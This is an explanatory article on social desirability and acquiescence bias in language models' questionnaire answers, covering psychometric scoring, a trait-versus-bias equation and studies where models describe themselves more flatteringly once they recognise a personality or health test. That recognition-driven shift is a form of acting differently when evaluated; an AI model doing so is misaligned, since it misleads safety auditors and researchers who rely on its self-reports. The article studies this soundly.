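# Social desirability and acquiescence bias in language models' questionnaire answers

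## Why language models are given questionnaires, and two ways the answers can mislead

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Researchers give them the same personality, value and honesty questionnaires that people take, and often treat the scores as facts about the model. Two biases can make those scores misleading. Social desirability bias shifts answers towards what society approves of and away from what is true of the respondent. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Psychologists developed both ideas in the mid-twentieth century to explain odd results from human test-takers.

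In a self-report questionnaire, the respondent rates statements as true or untrue of itself. Paulhus and Vazire, in *The Self-Report Method*, call self-report by far the most common way of assessing personality. They point out that it costs very little and that nobody has more information about a person than that person does. Questionnaires are also cheap to give to models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, paid $12.38 for about 38,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is much less clear whether a model has any special knowledge of itself.

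### From answers to a trait score

The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a free collection of personality statements. Its 50-item questionnaire is typical of those researchers give to models. Each statement is a Likert item, which the respondent rates on a graded scale, here from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). "Am the life of the party" is forward-keyed for extraversion, meaning that agreement counts towards the trait, while "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against it.

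Suppose a respondent answers 4 to the party item and 2 to the talking item. The 4 stays the same. The talking item is reverse-keyed, so under IPIP's scoring rule its answer is subtracted from 6, and the 2 becomes a 4. The trait score is the average of the two values, 4.0, which makes the respondent look fairly extraverted. (IPIP sums the values instead of averaging them, which doesn't change how respondents rank.) If the researcher forgot to reverse the talking item, the average would be 3.0, and a sociable respondent would appear to be in the middle of the scale.

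The 50 items cover the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. People generally approve of one end of each trait more than the other.

| Trait | Approved pole | Example item | Forward-keyed / reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | High | "Start conversations" (forward) | 5 / 5 |
| Agreeableness | High | "Insult people" (reverse) | 6 / 4 |
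| Conscientiousness | High | "Shirk my duties" (reverse) | 6 / 4 |
| Emotional stability | High | "Get upset easily" (reverse) | 2 / 8 |
| Openness (IPIP: intellect/imagination) | High | "Have a vivid imagination" (forward) | 7 / 3 |

Many questionnaires score the fourth trait in reverse and call it neuroticism, in which case low scores are the socially approved ones. Approval also varies by item. Admitting to "Insult people", for example, looks worse than admitting to "Don't talk a lot".

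### Why researchers test models this way

One reason to give language models questionnaires is to describe them, since people talk to them every day and want to know what they are like. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Large language model psychometrics* and found that the more advanced assistants, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, usually score high in openness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism. They see this profile as consistent with the assistants' design as helpful and even-tempered. That may be right, but an assistant that merely gave the answers people approve of would produce the same profile as one that really was considerate and calm.

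Questionnaires are also used in safety auditing, where ambiguous answers have more serious consequences. Some researchers have given models scales for the Dark Triad, a group of three traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) that psychologists associate with exploiting others. According to Ye and colleagues, early models such as GPT-3 scored above human averages on these scales, and some models kept part of the pattern even after safety training. A high score at least gives auditors a reason to look further, but a low score is harder to interpret because a model with a strong tendency to give approved answers would get one regardless of how it later behaved.

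Other researchers want models to answer surveys as a human sample would. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that this use requires more evidence than description does. The model must reproduce the spread of human answers, and must keep doing so when the researcher changes the task's wording or format. If people agree too readily with survey statements, a faithful simulation should do so to the same degree. A model without human biases would be a poor substitute for a human sample, and one with different biases would be worse.

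### Social desirability bias

The psychologist Allen Edwards brought social desirability to prominence in the 1950s. He asked one group of students to rate how desirable various traits were and another group to say which traits they had. The desirability ratings correlated so strongly with the self-descriptions that it was hard to tell what the self-descriptions measured. Edwards saw desirability mainly as a property of the questionnaire item. He thought every statement had a position on a scale from undesirable to desirable, which judges could identify.

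Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, objected that the scale Edwards built on this idea took its items from a clinical inventory, so the undesirable answers were mostly symptoms. A college student who denies having fitful and disturbed sleep may be trying to look good, or may simply sleep well. Crowne and Marlowe treated social desirability as a characteristic of the respondent rather than the item, defining it as a need to win approval by answering in a culturally acceptable way. They then looked for behaviour that society approves of but that hardly anyone manages, such as never having intensely disliked anyone. A respondent who claims a lot of this behaviour is probably not reporting facts. Among 120 students, scores on the new scale and on Edwards's correlated at only .35 (1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none), so the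 two scales were measuring rather different things.

The central difficulty is that a socially desirable answer is evidence of bias only if there is some reason to think it is false, and for most items on a personality test, nobody has checked whether the model's answer is true.

Later work separated respondents who know that they are flattering themselves from those who do not. Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, analysed the desirability scales then in use and found that they fell into two clusters. Impression management is deliberate and includes exaggeration, faking and lying. Self-deception is a favourable self-description that Reid's *Attribution and denial in socially desirable responding* calls "honestly-held". Paulhus's own questionnaire has items for each. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives the examples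 "I am a completely rational person" for self-deception and "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" for impression management, where the suspicious answer is a denial. Paulhus also compared anonymous with public testing. Scores on the impression-management scales rose most when answers were public, as expected if people were adjusting their answers to an audience.

The distinction between impression management and self-deception is the one that matters for judging a model's honesty, but it is also the hardest to apply to models. An impression manager reports something it doesn't believe, while a self-deceiver reports what it believes. Both can give identical answers, and it is an open question whether a model has beliefs behind its answers at all. Researchers can approximate Paulhus's anonymous and public conditions by changing how obvious the test is to the model. They have found shifts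 towards approved answers, but these shifts don't establish whether impression management or self-deception is the better description.

"Bias" therefore refers here to a pattern of answers and does not assume that the model wants to be liked. Training is enough to explain the pattern. Developers reward models for responses that human raters prefer, and Lin notes that this can produce both agreement and social desirability bias, since a model may endorse an item only because training rewarded similar endorsements. Ye and colleagues treat traits in general the same way, using "agreeableness" to describe a regularity in a model's output without making any claim about experience.

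### Acquiescence

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, defines acquiescence as the tendency to endorse an assertion regardless of its content, and estimates its average effect in people at about 10%. The estimate draws on studies that asked people to agree or disagree with pairs of opposites such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". Answers to such pairs should correlate strongly and negatively, but the average correlation across more than 40 studies was only −.22. In ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both.

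Eight further studies compared items that ask whether people agree with an assertion to forced-choice items. A forced-choice item asks which of two statements fits better, so the respondent cannot fully endorse both. On average, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than picked the same view when they had to choose.

Psychologists mostly explain acquiescence by an agreeable disposition, and sociologists by deference to an interviewer of higher status. Krosnick adds a third explanation, that people tend to look first for reasons to agree, and a tired or unmotivated respondent stops before reaching the reasons to disagree. None of these explanations obviously applies to a model. A model does not get bored partway through a questionnaire, and if it agrees too much, the cause has to be its training data, its later training or the form of the prompt.

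A language model might not agree too much. In Braun's English-language tests, which used questions about legal texts, all five models moved towards the word "no" when a neutral choice became a yes/no question, and four of the five did so even when "no" meant agreement. This is directional response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the content. Acquiescence is the form of it that favours agreement, so the term doesn't fit these results.

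Social desirability bias and acquiescence can push an answer in opposite directions. If a respondent's accurate answer to "Get irritated easily" is 3, social desirability bias might lower it to 2, which is reverse-scored as 4 and makes the respondent look calmer than it is. Acquiescence might raise the answer to 4, which is reverse-scored as 2 and makes the respondent look more irritable. On "Am relaxed most of the time", both distortions raise the answer, so a researcher who sees a 4 cannot tell whether it came from social desirability bias, acquiescence or a relaxed respondent.

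This is why test designers mix forward- and reverse-keyed items. With equal numbers of each, Paulhus and Vazire explain, a respondent cannot reach a high score simply by saying yes. The IPIP questionnaire balances the two only for extraversion. Someone who ticked 5 for all fifty statements would score 3.0 on extraversion, but 3.8 on intellect and 1.8 on emotional stability, and so would appear imaginative and rather neurotic. Balanced keys don't reduce social desirability bias, which moves answers to both kinds of item towards the socially approved end of the trait.

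### Giving a test to a model, and reading the result

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on example conversations and on human judgements of its answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model that acts as an assistant. Most of the models that the public uses, and most that researchers test, are instruction-tuned. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models is useful because a bias that appears only after tuning presumably came from the tuning.

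A model can answer all fifty items of a questionnaire in one conversation, as a person would in one sitting, but each answer then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Lin points out that the resulting consistency may come from the conversation rather than from any trait, because if an accident of wording decided the first answer, the later ones may simply follow it. To avoid this, researchers can use a fresh context for every item, meaning a new conversation in which the model sees no earlier items or answers. Braun sent every question this way. The choice also affects test recognition, a model's ability to tell that the items come from a psychological test or other evaluation. Fifty self-descriptions with a five-point scale are much easier to recognize as a test than a single remark about parties.

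Studies often report the size of a bias in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and is the square root of their average squared distance from it. Crowne and Marlowe's 120 students averaged 13.72 on a 33-item scale, with a standard deviation of 5.78. A shift of one standard deviation would take an average student to 19.5, above roughly 84% of the group, since the scores were close to a bell curve. This unit lets researchers compare results from questionnaires of different lengths, but the reported size depends on whose standard deviation they use. Models often vary less than people do, so the same shift looks larger in the model's standard deviations than in human ones. Treating a thousand runs of one model as a thousand respondents makes results look far more precise than they are, and Lin lists it among the field's common mistakes.

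Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one scale vary together. The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

where a variance is a standard deviation squared. If two items each have a variance of 1 and always move together, their total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 1. If they are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0.

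A high alpha is easily mistaken for evidence of validity, the degree to which a score reflects what it is said to measure. The distortions described above can make this mistake worse by inflating alpha. Lin describes how a general pull towards desirable answers can do this by making items that should measure separate traits rise and fall together. Acquiescence has a similar effect on any scale whose items are all keyed in the same direction. Balancing the keys usually lowers alpha, as Paulhus and Vazire warn, so a questionnaire with a lower alpha may well be the better one.

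Evidence of validity has to come from outside the questionnaire. For human respondents there is a good deal of it, such as the correlation of about .40 to .60 between scores on established Big Five measures and the pooled ratings of people who know the respondent well. As Lin argues, this evidence does not extend to a language model just because the model can fill in the form. The IPIP instructions ask respondents to describe themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, and it is hard to say what a model is doing when it follows them.

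## What reverse-keyed items can and cannot separate

A sociable respondent rejects reverse-keyed extraversion items, while one who just agrees with most things accepts them, so these items can distinguish the two. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) expressed this old idea as a short equation and applied it to language models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Adding one term to the equation shows why reverse-keyed items do not help against social desirability bias.

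### The measurement model

The equation splits a single answer into parts:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

- x is the respondent's answer to one item, before any flipping.
- m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- k is the item's key: +1 if the item is forward-keyed and −1 if it is reverse-keyed. (It has nothing to do with the k in the formula for alpha, which counts items.)
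- θ (theta) is the respondent's level on the trait, in the same units as the answers.
- b is the respondent's directional response bias, positive for yea-saying and negative for nay-saying.
- ε (epsilon) is noise, meaning anything else that moves this answer up or down. It averages zero.

The key multiplies the trait but not the bias. Meyer and colleagues use two neuroticism items as examples, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A respondent with a neuroticism level of 4 and no bias would, on average, answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second. A bias of 0.5 would raise these averages to 4.5 and 2.5.

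Over many items the noise mostly cancels. Call the average answer to the forward-keyed items F and the average unflipped answer to the reverse-keyed items R. Then

F = θ + b
R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Solving for each gives the two estimates:

trait = m + (F − R)/2
bias = (F + R)/2 − m

The numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items need not be equal, because each set is averaged separately. Each set only needs enough items for its average to be stable. Meyer and colleagues, for example, had 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed neuroticism items.

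Here are three respondents on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Respondent | Forward mean (F) | Reverse mean (R) | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

For A, half the difference between the means is 1.0, so its trait score is 4.0. Half their sum is 3.2, so its bias is 0.2. B agrees with nearly everything. Half the difference between its means is only 0.2, so B is close to average on the trait and has a bias of 1.0. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give both A and B a score of 4.2.

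If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, an ordinary trait score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, where θ is the trait estimate and b is the bias. The score includes the whole bias when no items are reverse-keyed and none of it when half are. This is why someone who ticks 5 throughout the IPIP questionnaire scores 3.8 on intellect. Their trait estimate is 3, their bias is 2 and three in ten intellect items are reverse-keyed, so the score is 3 + 0.4 × 2.

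The same reasoning applies to choice tasks. In a gambling task, k indicates whether the option labelled B is the risky one. A respondent who likes risk picks whichever option is risky, while one who prefers the label B picks B every time. If the risky option is always B, nobody can tell the two apart. Meyer and colleagues use the term "response orthogonality" for the presence of items on which trait and bias lead to opposite answers. They point out that many widely used instruments have few reverse-keyed items or none.

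### Why the same arithmetic misses social desirability

Respondent C looks like the ideal test-taker, with a strong trait, no bias and no contradictions. But C might be faking.

To see this, let d be the distance by which a respondent moves each answer towards the approved option. On a trait whose high end people approve of, such as agreeableness, that means moving up on forward-keyed items and down on reverse-keyed ones:

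F = θ + b + d
R = 2m − θ + b − d

Putting these into the two estimates gives a trait of θ + d and a bias of b. All of the social desirability has gone into the trait estimate. C's answers fit a respondent with an agreeableness of 4.8 who reports it accurately. They fit equally well a respondent with an agreeableness of 3.6 who adds 1.2 points of flattery to every answer, since 3.6 + 1.2 is 4.8 and 6 − 3.6 − 1.2 is 1.2. More items of either key wouldn't help, because θ and d only ever appear as a sum. (On neuroticism, where people approve of the low end, the estimate is θ − d, and the problem is the same.)

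Balanced keying exposes acquiescence but not social desirability. Reverse-keyed items catch a respondent that ignores the items' content. A respondent that wants to look agreeable pays attention to the content, and will deny insulting people as readily as it claims to sympathize with them. A researcher who screened respondents for consistency would therefore exclude B and keep C, whether or not C was telling the truth.

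The argument depends on approval following the key, so that agreeing with forward-keyed items looks good and agreeing with reverse-keyed items looks bad, or the other way round for a trait like neuroticism. On personality questionnaires it usually does. Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, had 50 Swedish students rate the desirability of items from 1 (undesirable) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (desirable). The items included 200 from the 300-item IPIP inventory, the personality questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues gave to language models. After the researchers reversed the reverse-keyed items and counted neuroticism as emotional stability, the average rating was 6.55. Most parts of the inventory have an obviously approved end, though students rated the items on excitement seeking as roughly neutral.

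Kulas, Klahr and Knights (2019), in *Confound it! Social desirability and the "reverse-scoring" method effect*, examined 16 measures on which earlier researchers had found that reverse-keyed items behave oddly as a group. In 15 of them, an item's keying was associated with its desirability. The measures were not a random sample, since all of them had already shown this odd behavior. Still, the results suggest that the effect psychologists attributed to reverse scoring may often have been a reaction to unflattering statements.

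### Whether a group differs in trait or in bias

The estimates so far describe one respondent at a time. To tell whether many models' answers differ because their traits differ or because their biases do, a researcher can use ρ (rho), the correlation between F and R across respondents.

If a group's members differ only in the trait, those with higher forward means have lower reverse means, so the correlation ρ between the two means is −1. If they differ only in bias, those who tend to agree with any item score high on both means and those who tend to disagree score low on both, so ρ is +1. In real groups, ρ falls between these two values.

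To find out where, write σθ² for the variance of the trait across respondents and σb² for the variance of the bias, and assume that the two are independent. The covariance of F and R measures how far they rise and fall together. Bias enters both means with a plus sign and contributes +σb². The trait enters one with a plus and the other with a minus, and contributes −σθ². F and R each have a variance of σb² + σθ², leaving noise aside. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

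ρ = (σb² − σθ²) / (σb² + σθ²)

This is negative when traits vary more than biases and positive when biases vary more than traits. Now let the bias share be the part of the total that comes from bias, σb² / (σb² + σθ²). The trait's part is 1 minus that share, so ρ equals the bias share minus (1 − the bias share), and rearranging gives

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

Among 20,993 people, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 for neuroticism, which makes the bias share 0.09, and −0.69 for agreeableness, which makes it about 0.16. The variation in people's answers to this questionnaire therefore comes mostly from differences between the people themselves. Across 56 language models, the correlations were positive on all five traits.

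The bias share depends on differences between respondents, not on their average level. If every model in a group inflated its agreeableness by one point, σθ² and ρ would stay the same, because the formula has no term for what the models have in common. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) includes a part for this in its finer breakdown of models' ratings of words, along with one for directional bias and one for each model's particular reactions to particular words.

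The bias share can be large even when there is a lot of social desirability. Meyer and colleagues write that social desirability appears as trait variance and so can't be the bias they measured. That is right if it shifts models' scores by different amounts, but if it shifts them all by the same amount, it adds no variance of any kind. And if training pushes every model towards nearly the same approved profile, the trait variance shrinks and the bias share rises. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for the trait and 0.2 for the bias, the share is 0.04/0.05, or 80%, even though neither varies much.

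### What has to be true for the estimates to work

*Measuring single constructs by single items*, which presents a very short personality inventory, says that balanced keying would remove acquiescence completely only under "several improbable assumptions", and the equation above requires similar ones.

The first assumption is that bias is additive, moving every answer by the same amount. This can fail near the ends of the scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, a respondent with a trait of 4.8 and a bias of 1 would average 5.8 on forward-keyed items, but the average can't go above 5. The reverse-keyed mean is 2.2, as expected, so the estimates come out at 4.4 for the trait and 0.6 for the bias, both too low. This matters for language models because so many of their answers are already near the socially approved end.

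Some respondents also habitually pick the ends of the scale. Paulhus and Vazire note that balancing the key doesn't correct for this extreme responding, which works in both directions. Someone whose considered answers would be 4 and 2, but who always picks the ends, answers 5 and 1 and gets a trait estimate of 5 and a bias estimate of zero. Extreme responding is therefore a third possible explanation for respondent C.

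The equation also treats a reverse-keyed item as the mirror image of a forward-keyed one. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, argue that this is often false, using height as an example. A person of average height can truthfully reject both "I am tall" and "I am short". If that person answers 2 to each, the trait estimate is 3, which is correct, but the bias estimate is −1, which looks like strong nay-saying. If the items are changed to "I am not tall" and "I am not short", the same person truthfully answers 4 to each and looks like a strong yea-sayer. Elek and colleagues say that most of their linguistic argument still needs testing, but the height example doesn't depend on it.

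A milder failure occurs when the reverse-keyed items are harder to agree with. If everyone answers them half a point lower than the equation predicts, each trait estimate is a quarter of a point too high and each bias estimate a quarter of a point too low. The correlation ρ is unaffected because the shift is the same for everyone. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out differences in item difficulty.

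Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) warn in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* that reversed items can confuse people, especially when the reversal depends on a word like "not". Suppose a talkative respondent with a true trait of 4 overlooks the "don't" in "Don't talk a lot" and makes the same mistake on every other reverse-keyed item. Both means are then 4, so the estimates are an average trait and a bias of +1. A quiet respondent with a trait of 2 who makes the same mistake gets a bias of −1. In a group of such respondents, ρ would be +1 and the bias share 100%, although none of them has any tendency to agree or disagree. Language models handle negation unreliably, so this could have been a serious objection to the results of Meyer and colleagues, but leaving out the reverse-keyed items with negations changed their correlations by no more than 0.08.

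Two other conditions matter less. Noise adds to the variances of F and R but not to their covariance, so it pulls ρ towards zero and the bias share towards one half. Meyer and colleagues consider this effect negligible with at least 24 items of each key per trait. Dependence between trait and bias affects the size of ρ more than its sign. If yea-sayers tended to be more extraverted, for instance, the two trait-bias terms would cancel in the covariance of F and R, but the actual correlation would be further from zero than the formula for ρ gives, so a bias share calculated from that correlation would be too far from one half.

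### Evidence that could reveal social desirability

A researcher can separate θ from d only by changing one while holding the other fixed, or by measuring one of them independently.

The simplest way to separate desirability bias, d, from the trait is to change the context. If the same respondent has a trait estimate of 4.8 when the test is obvious and 4.3 when it isn't, and the trait hasn't changed, then d has fallen by 0.5. Paulhus's comparison of anonymous with public testing uses this method. It measures only the change in d, because any flattery present in both contexts cancels out. It also assumes that the trait stays the same when the context changes, which is less safe to assume for a language model than for a person.

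Ratings of the items' desirability offer a second way if the questionnaire describes each end of a trait in both approved and disapproved terms. *Descriptive consistency and social desirability in self- and peer reports* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1989) used sets of four words such as firm, severe, lenient and lax. Firm and severe describe strictness, and lenient and lax its opposite, but people approve of being firm or lenient and disapprove of being severe or lax. The words can therefore be keyed for approval separately from strictness, and half the difference between the average answers to the approved and disapproved words estimates d.

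Suppose a respondent answers 4.5 to firm, 2.5 to severe, 3.5 to lenient and 1.5 to lax (each an average over several similar words). The approved words average 4.0 and the disapproved ones 2.0, so d is 1.0. The strict words average 3.5 and the other two 2.5, so strictness is 3.5. All four average 3.0, so there is no acquiescence. If the researcher had used only firm as a forward-keyed item and lenient as a reverse-keyed one, F would have been 4.5 and R 3.5, and the respondent's liking for approved words would have looked like one point of acquiescence.

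Borkenau and Ostendorf gave 20 such sets to 300 German adults. With yes/no items, 59.2% of the response patterns claimed two opposite but flattering traits, such as being more firm than lax and also more lenient than severe. Only 3.5% claimed two opposite unflattering ones. Some of the flattering claims were no doubt accurate, because severe and lax are more extreme than firm and lenient, and a person in the middle can truthfully reject both extremes. But the pattern persisted on six-point scales, where people who gave themselves the most favourable rating on one scale chose the favourable side of its partner about 75% of the time. The two scales in a pair correlated at −0.04 on average across respondents. This correlation can be interpreted like ρ, with approval in place of agreement, so a value this close to zero means that content and approval mattered about equally. Franchi, Valentini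 and colleagues (2024) have since used the same four-way design to measure socio-emotional skills in 431 people.

One of the German sets translates roughly as candid, diplomatic, tactless and dishonest. A respondent who claims the first two and denies the last two would get a high estimate of d, but some people really are both candid and diplomatic. The design shows how much a respondent prefers approved words, but it does not show whether that preference is unwarranted.

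Researchers can also measure social desirability with separate items and subtract it statistically. Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, fitted an equation with terms for trait, acquiescence and social desirability to Spanish students' answers. They could estimate acquiescence from the personality items, but for social desirability they had to add four items from another questionnaire. The correction apparently removed some real agreeableness along with the bias. Paulhus and Vazire advise against such corrections because they usually remove valid differences between people.

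The remaining option is to compare the self-report with an outside criterion, meaning an independent measurement of the trait. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gives language models personas with known profiles, which serve as the criterion. It also uses the other kinds of evidence, by instructing the models to answer honestly or to make a good impression and by pairing items with matching desirability ratings. For people, the usual criterion is the opinion of someone who knows them, and it has to be free of the bias it is meant to check. Borkenau and Ostendorf asked three acquaintances to rate each respondent on the same scales. The acquaintances chose the flattering side of both scales in 61% of cases, against 66% for the respondents themselves. They also rated the people with the most flattering self-descriptions as less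 neurotic and more conscientious than the others. Those people may really have been calmer and more diligent, but the respondents had picked their own raters, who may have rated them generously.

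## Experiments that vary how obvious the test is

A whole personality questionnaire is easier to recognize than a single item from it. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues used that difference to look for social desirability bias in language models in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024). They gave models the same items in batches of different sizes, so the items themselves couldn't explain any shift in the average answer towards the socially approved end as the batches grew. The paper seems to have been the first to show that models describe themselves more flatteringly when a test is easier to spot.

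### From one item to twenty

The questionnaire had 100 IPIP items on the Big Five, each with a five-point scale. The model received much the same instructions that people get and was also told to reply with exactly one number per item. Each batch of items went in a new conversation, so one pass through the questionnaire took 100 conversations with one item per batch and five with 20. The researchers ran 30 passes at each batch size.

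GPT-4's neuroticism score averaged 2.87 when it was given one item at a time and 2.02 when it was given 20. Its scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness rose by about 0.75 points between the same two conditions. In human standard deviations, neuroticism fell by 1.10 and the other four traits rose by about 1.22, an average shift of 1.2. A shift of that size would move an average person above about 88% of the population. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers, Aadesh Salecha compares it to talking to someone average who, five questions later, is in the 90th percentile for extraversion.

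Salecha and colleagues then compared eight models at one item and at ten.

| Model | Developer | Average change (points) | Average change (human standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 0.41 | 0.62 |
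| Llama 3 | Meta | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.71 | 1.06 |

GPT-4 had made most of its shift by ten items (0.71 points, against about 0.77 at twenty). The averages in the table ignore the direction of each trait's change, so random variation alone would produce a small positive number. This hardly affects the results for GPT-4 or Llama 3, but Llama 2's 0.12 is weak evidence of a shift, though the researchers report that all eight models shifted towards the approved ends. They also say that all their runs took place between August and December 2023, which can't be right for the two Claude 3 models, whose version labels carry the date 29 February 2024.

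### Linking the shift to test recognition

A bigger batch changes several things at once, so the shift could have causes other than test recognition. Salecha and colleagues offered two more pieces of evidence that recognition was the cause.

The researchers first checked whether the models could recognize a personality survey. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source correctly more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% and GPT-3.5 45%. The researchers say that recognition seems to go with the size of the bias. This is broadly true, but there are few models to compare and the order isn't perfect, since PaLM 2 recognized the survey more often than GPT-3.5 but its answers shifted less. Also, a model that can identify a survey when asked about it may not use that ability when the prompt asks only for numbers.

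The other experiment is more convincing because it kept the number of items at one and changed only the description of the task. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey and then showed it a single item. Its answers moved towards the socially desirable ends of the scales about as far as they did when it saw five items without being told what they were.

The match between the label and five items doesn't explain the whole shift. With five items, GPT-4 could already name the survey more than 90% of the time, so any further shift between five and twenty items must come from something else, or from a kind of recognition beyond naming the test.

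Johannes Eichstaedt, the other researcher in the Stanford HAI interview, suspects that models learned from their training text to give more flattering answers when they recognize a survey, and that training on human ratings then reinforced this behaviour. He adds that nobody ever instructed a model to answer personality surveys this way. Salecha thinks it is hard to attribute the effect to any one stage of training.

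Several checks left the shift more or less unchanged. The researchers presented the items in their original order, shuffled within each trait, and shuffled completely. They rewrote the items by hand, in case GPT-4 was repeating answers it had memorized with the original wording. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 1.2. Only reverse-keying every item made much difference, cutting the shift by roughly half.

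The result on item order can be true even though Tosato, Helbling and colleagues found, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, that reordering alone could change scores substantially. They gave open models a 44-item Big Five inventory and a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire in 250 random orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, a rough measure of its size), answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points. Order can push an answer up in one run and down in the next, so the average over 30 runs will barely move. The check by Salecha and colleagues shows that no particular order produced the flattering average, but order can still affect the scores in a single run.

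The researchers also present high internal consistency as a sign of reliability, with an alpha above 0.8 for each trait and above 0.93 for all 100 items together. The second figure is a slight concern, because a bias towards socially approved answers can raise alpha across traits that are supposed to be separate. It is only weak evidence of that bias, though, because with 100 items an average correlation of about 0.12 between items is enough to produce an alpha of 0.93.

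### Health questionnaires

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, looked for the same shift on four questionnaires that doctors use to screen patients, covering anxiety (the GAD-7), depression (the PHQ-9), alcohol use (AUDIT) and general lifestyle (FANTASTIC). The models were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering. The prompts told each model to imagine being a random member of the public, so the answers describe an invented person and are not strictly self-reports.

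In the "naive" condition, the model saw each item in a separate conversation. In the "informed" condition, it saw the whole questionnaire at once. The name "informed" is a little misleading, since the model saw more items but was not told what the questionnaire was for. O'Malley collected 100 complete sets of answers for each combination of model, questionnaire and condition, and reran any item that a model refused to answer, as sometimes happened with questions about self-harm.

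The table gives the average total for single items first and for the whole questionnaire second. Higher scores are worse on the first three questionnaires and better on the last.

| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | Published human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (0–27) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | about 3 |
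| Alcohol (0–40) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (up to 100) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

Every model reported fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression when it could see the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o mini changed most, by 2.4 human standard deviations on anxiety and 3.4 on depression, and o1 changed least, by 0.9 and 0.7. All four models also gave healthier answers about lifestyle, by 0.9 to 1.4 standard deviations. These shifts are in the same direction as those Salecha and colleagues found, and many are larger.

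The models' results diverged on alcohol. The two reasoning models reported less drinking when they saw all the items, as expected. Both scored above 8, the usual threshold for hazardous drinking, when they saw single items, and o1 fell just below 8 when it saw them all. GPT-4o hardly changed, perhaps because its score was already low. GPT-4o mini reported about twice as much drinking when it saw all the items, the opposite of what social desirability bias predicts. In all, 14 of the 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant shift towards the approved answer.

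O'Malley also expresses the shifts in the models' own standard deviations, which gives very large figures, such as 8.6 for GPT-4o mini's change on anxiety. The model's answers barely varied between trials, so almost any change would look huge on that measure, and O'Malley warns against interpreting it as one would for people.

### What else changes in a larger batch

Test recognition is not the only possible explanation for the effect of batch size. A larger batch of items also makes the prompt longer, lets a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, and provides context for items that are vague on their own, and any of these could change the answers.

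Length is the easiest confound to address, at least for personality items. The short label that Salecha and colleagues added moved GPT-4's answers as much as four extra items did. O'Malley relies on this result to favour the recognition account, but didn't run an equivalent test on the health questionnaires or measure whether the models recognized them. The design assumes that models recognize a questionnaire from the full set of items but not from a single item. That is plausible, but the screening questions are widely reproduced, and some may be recognizable alone.

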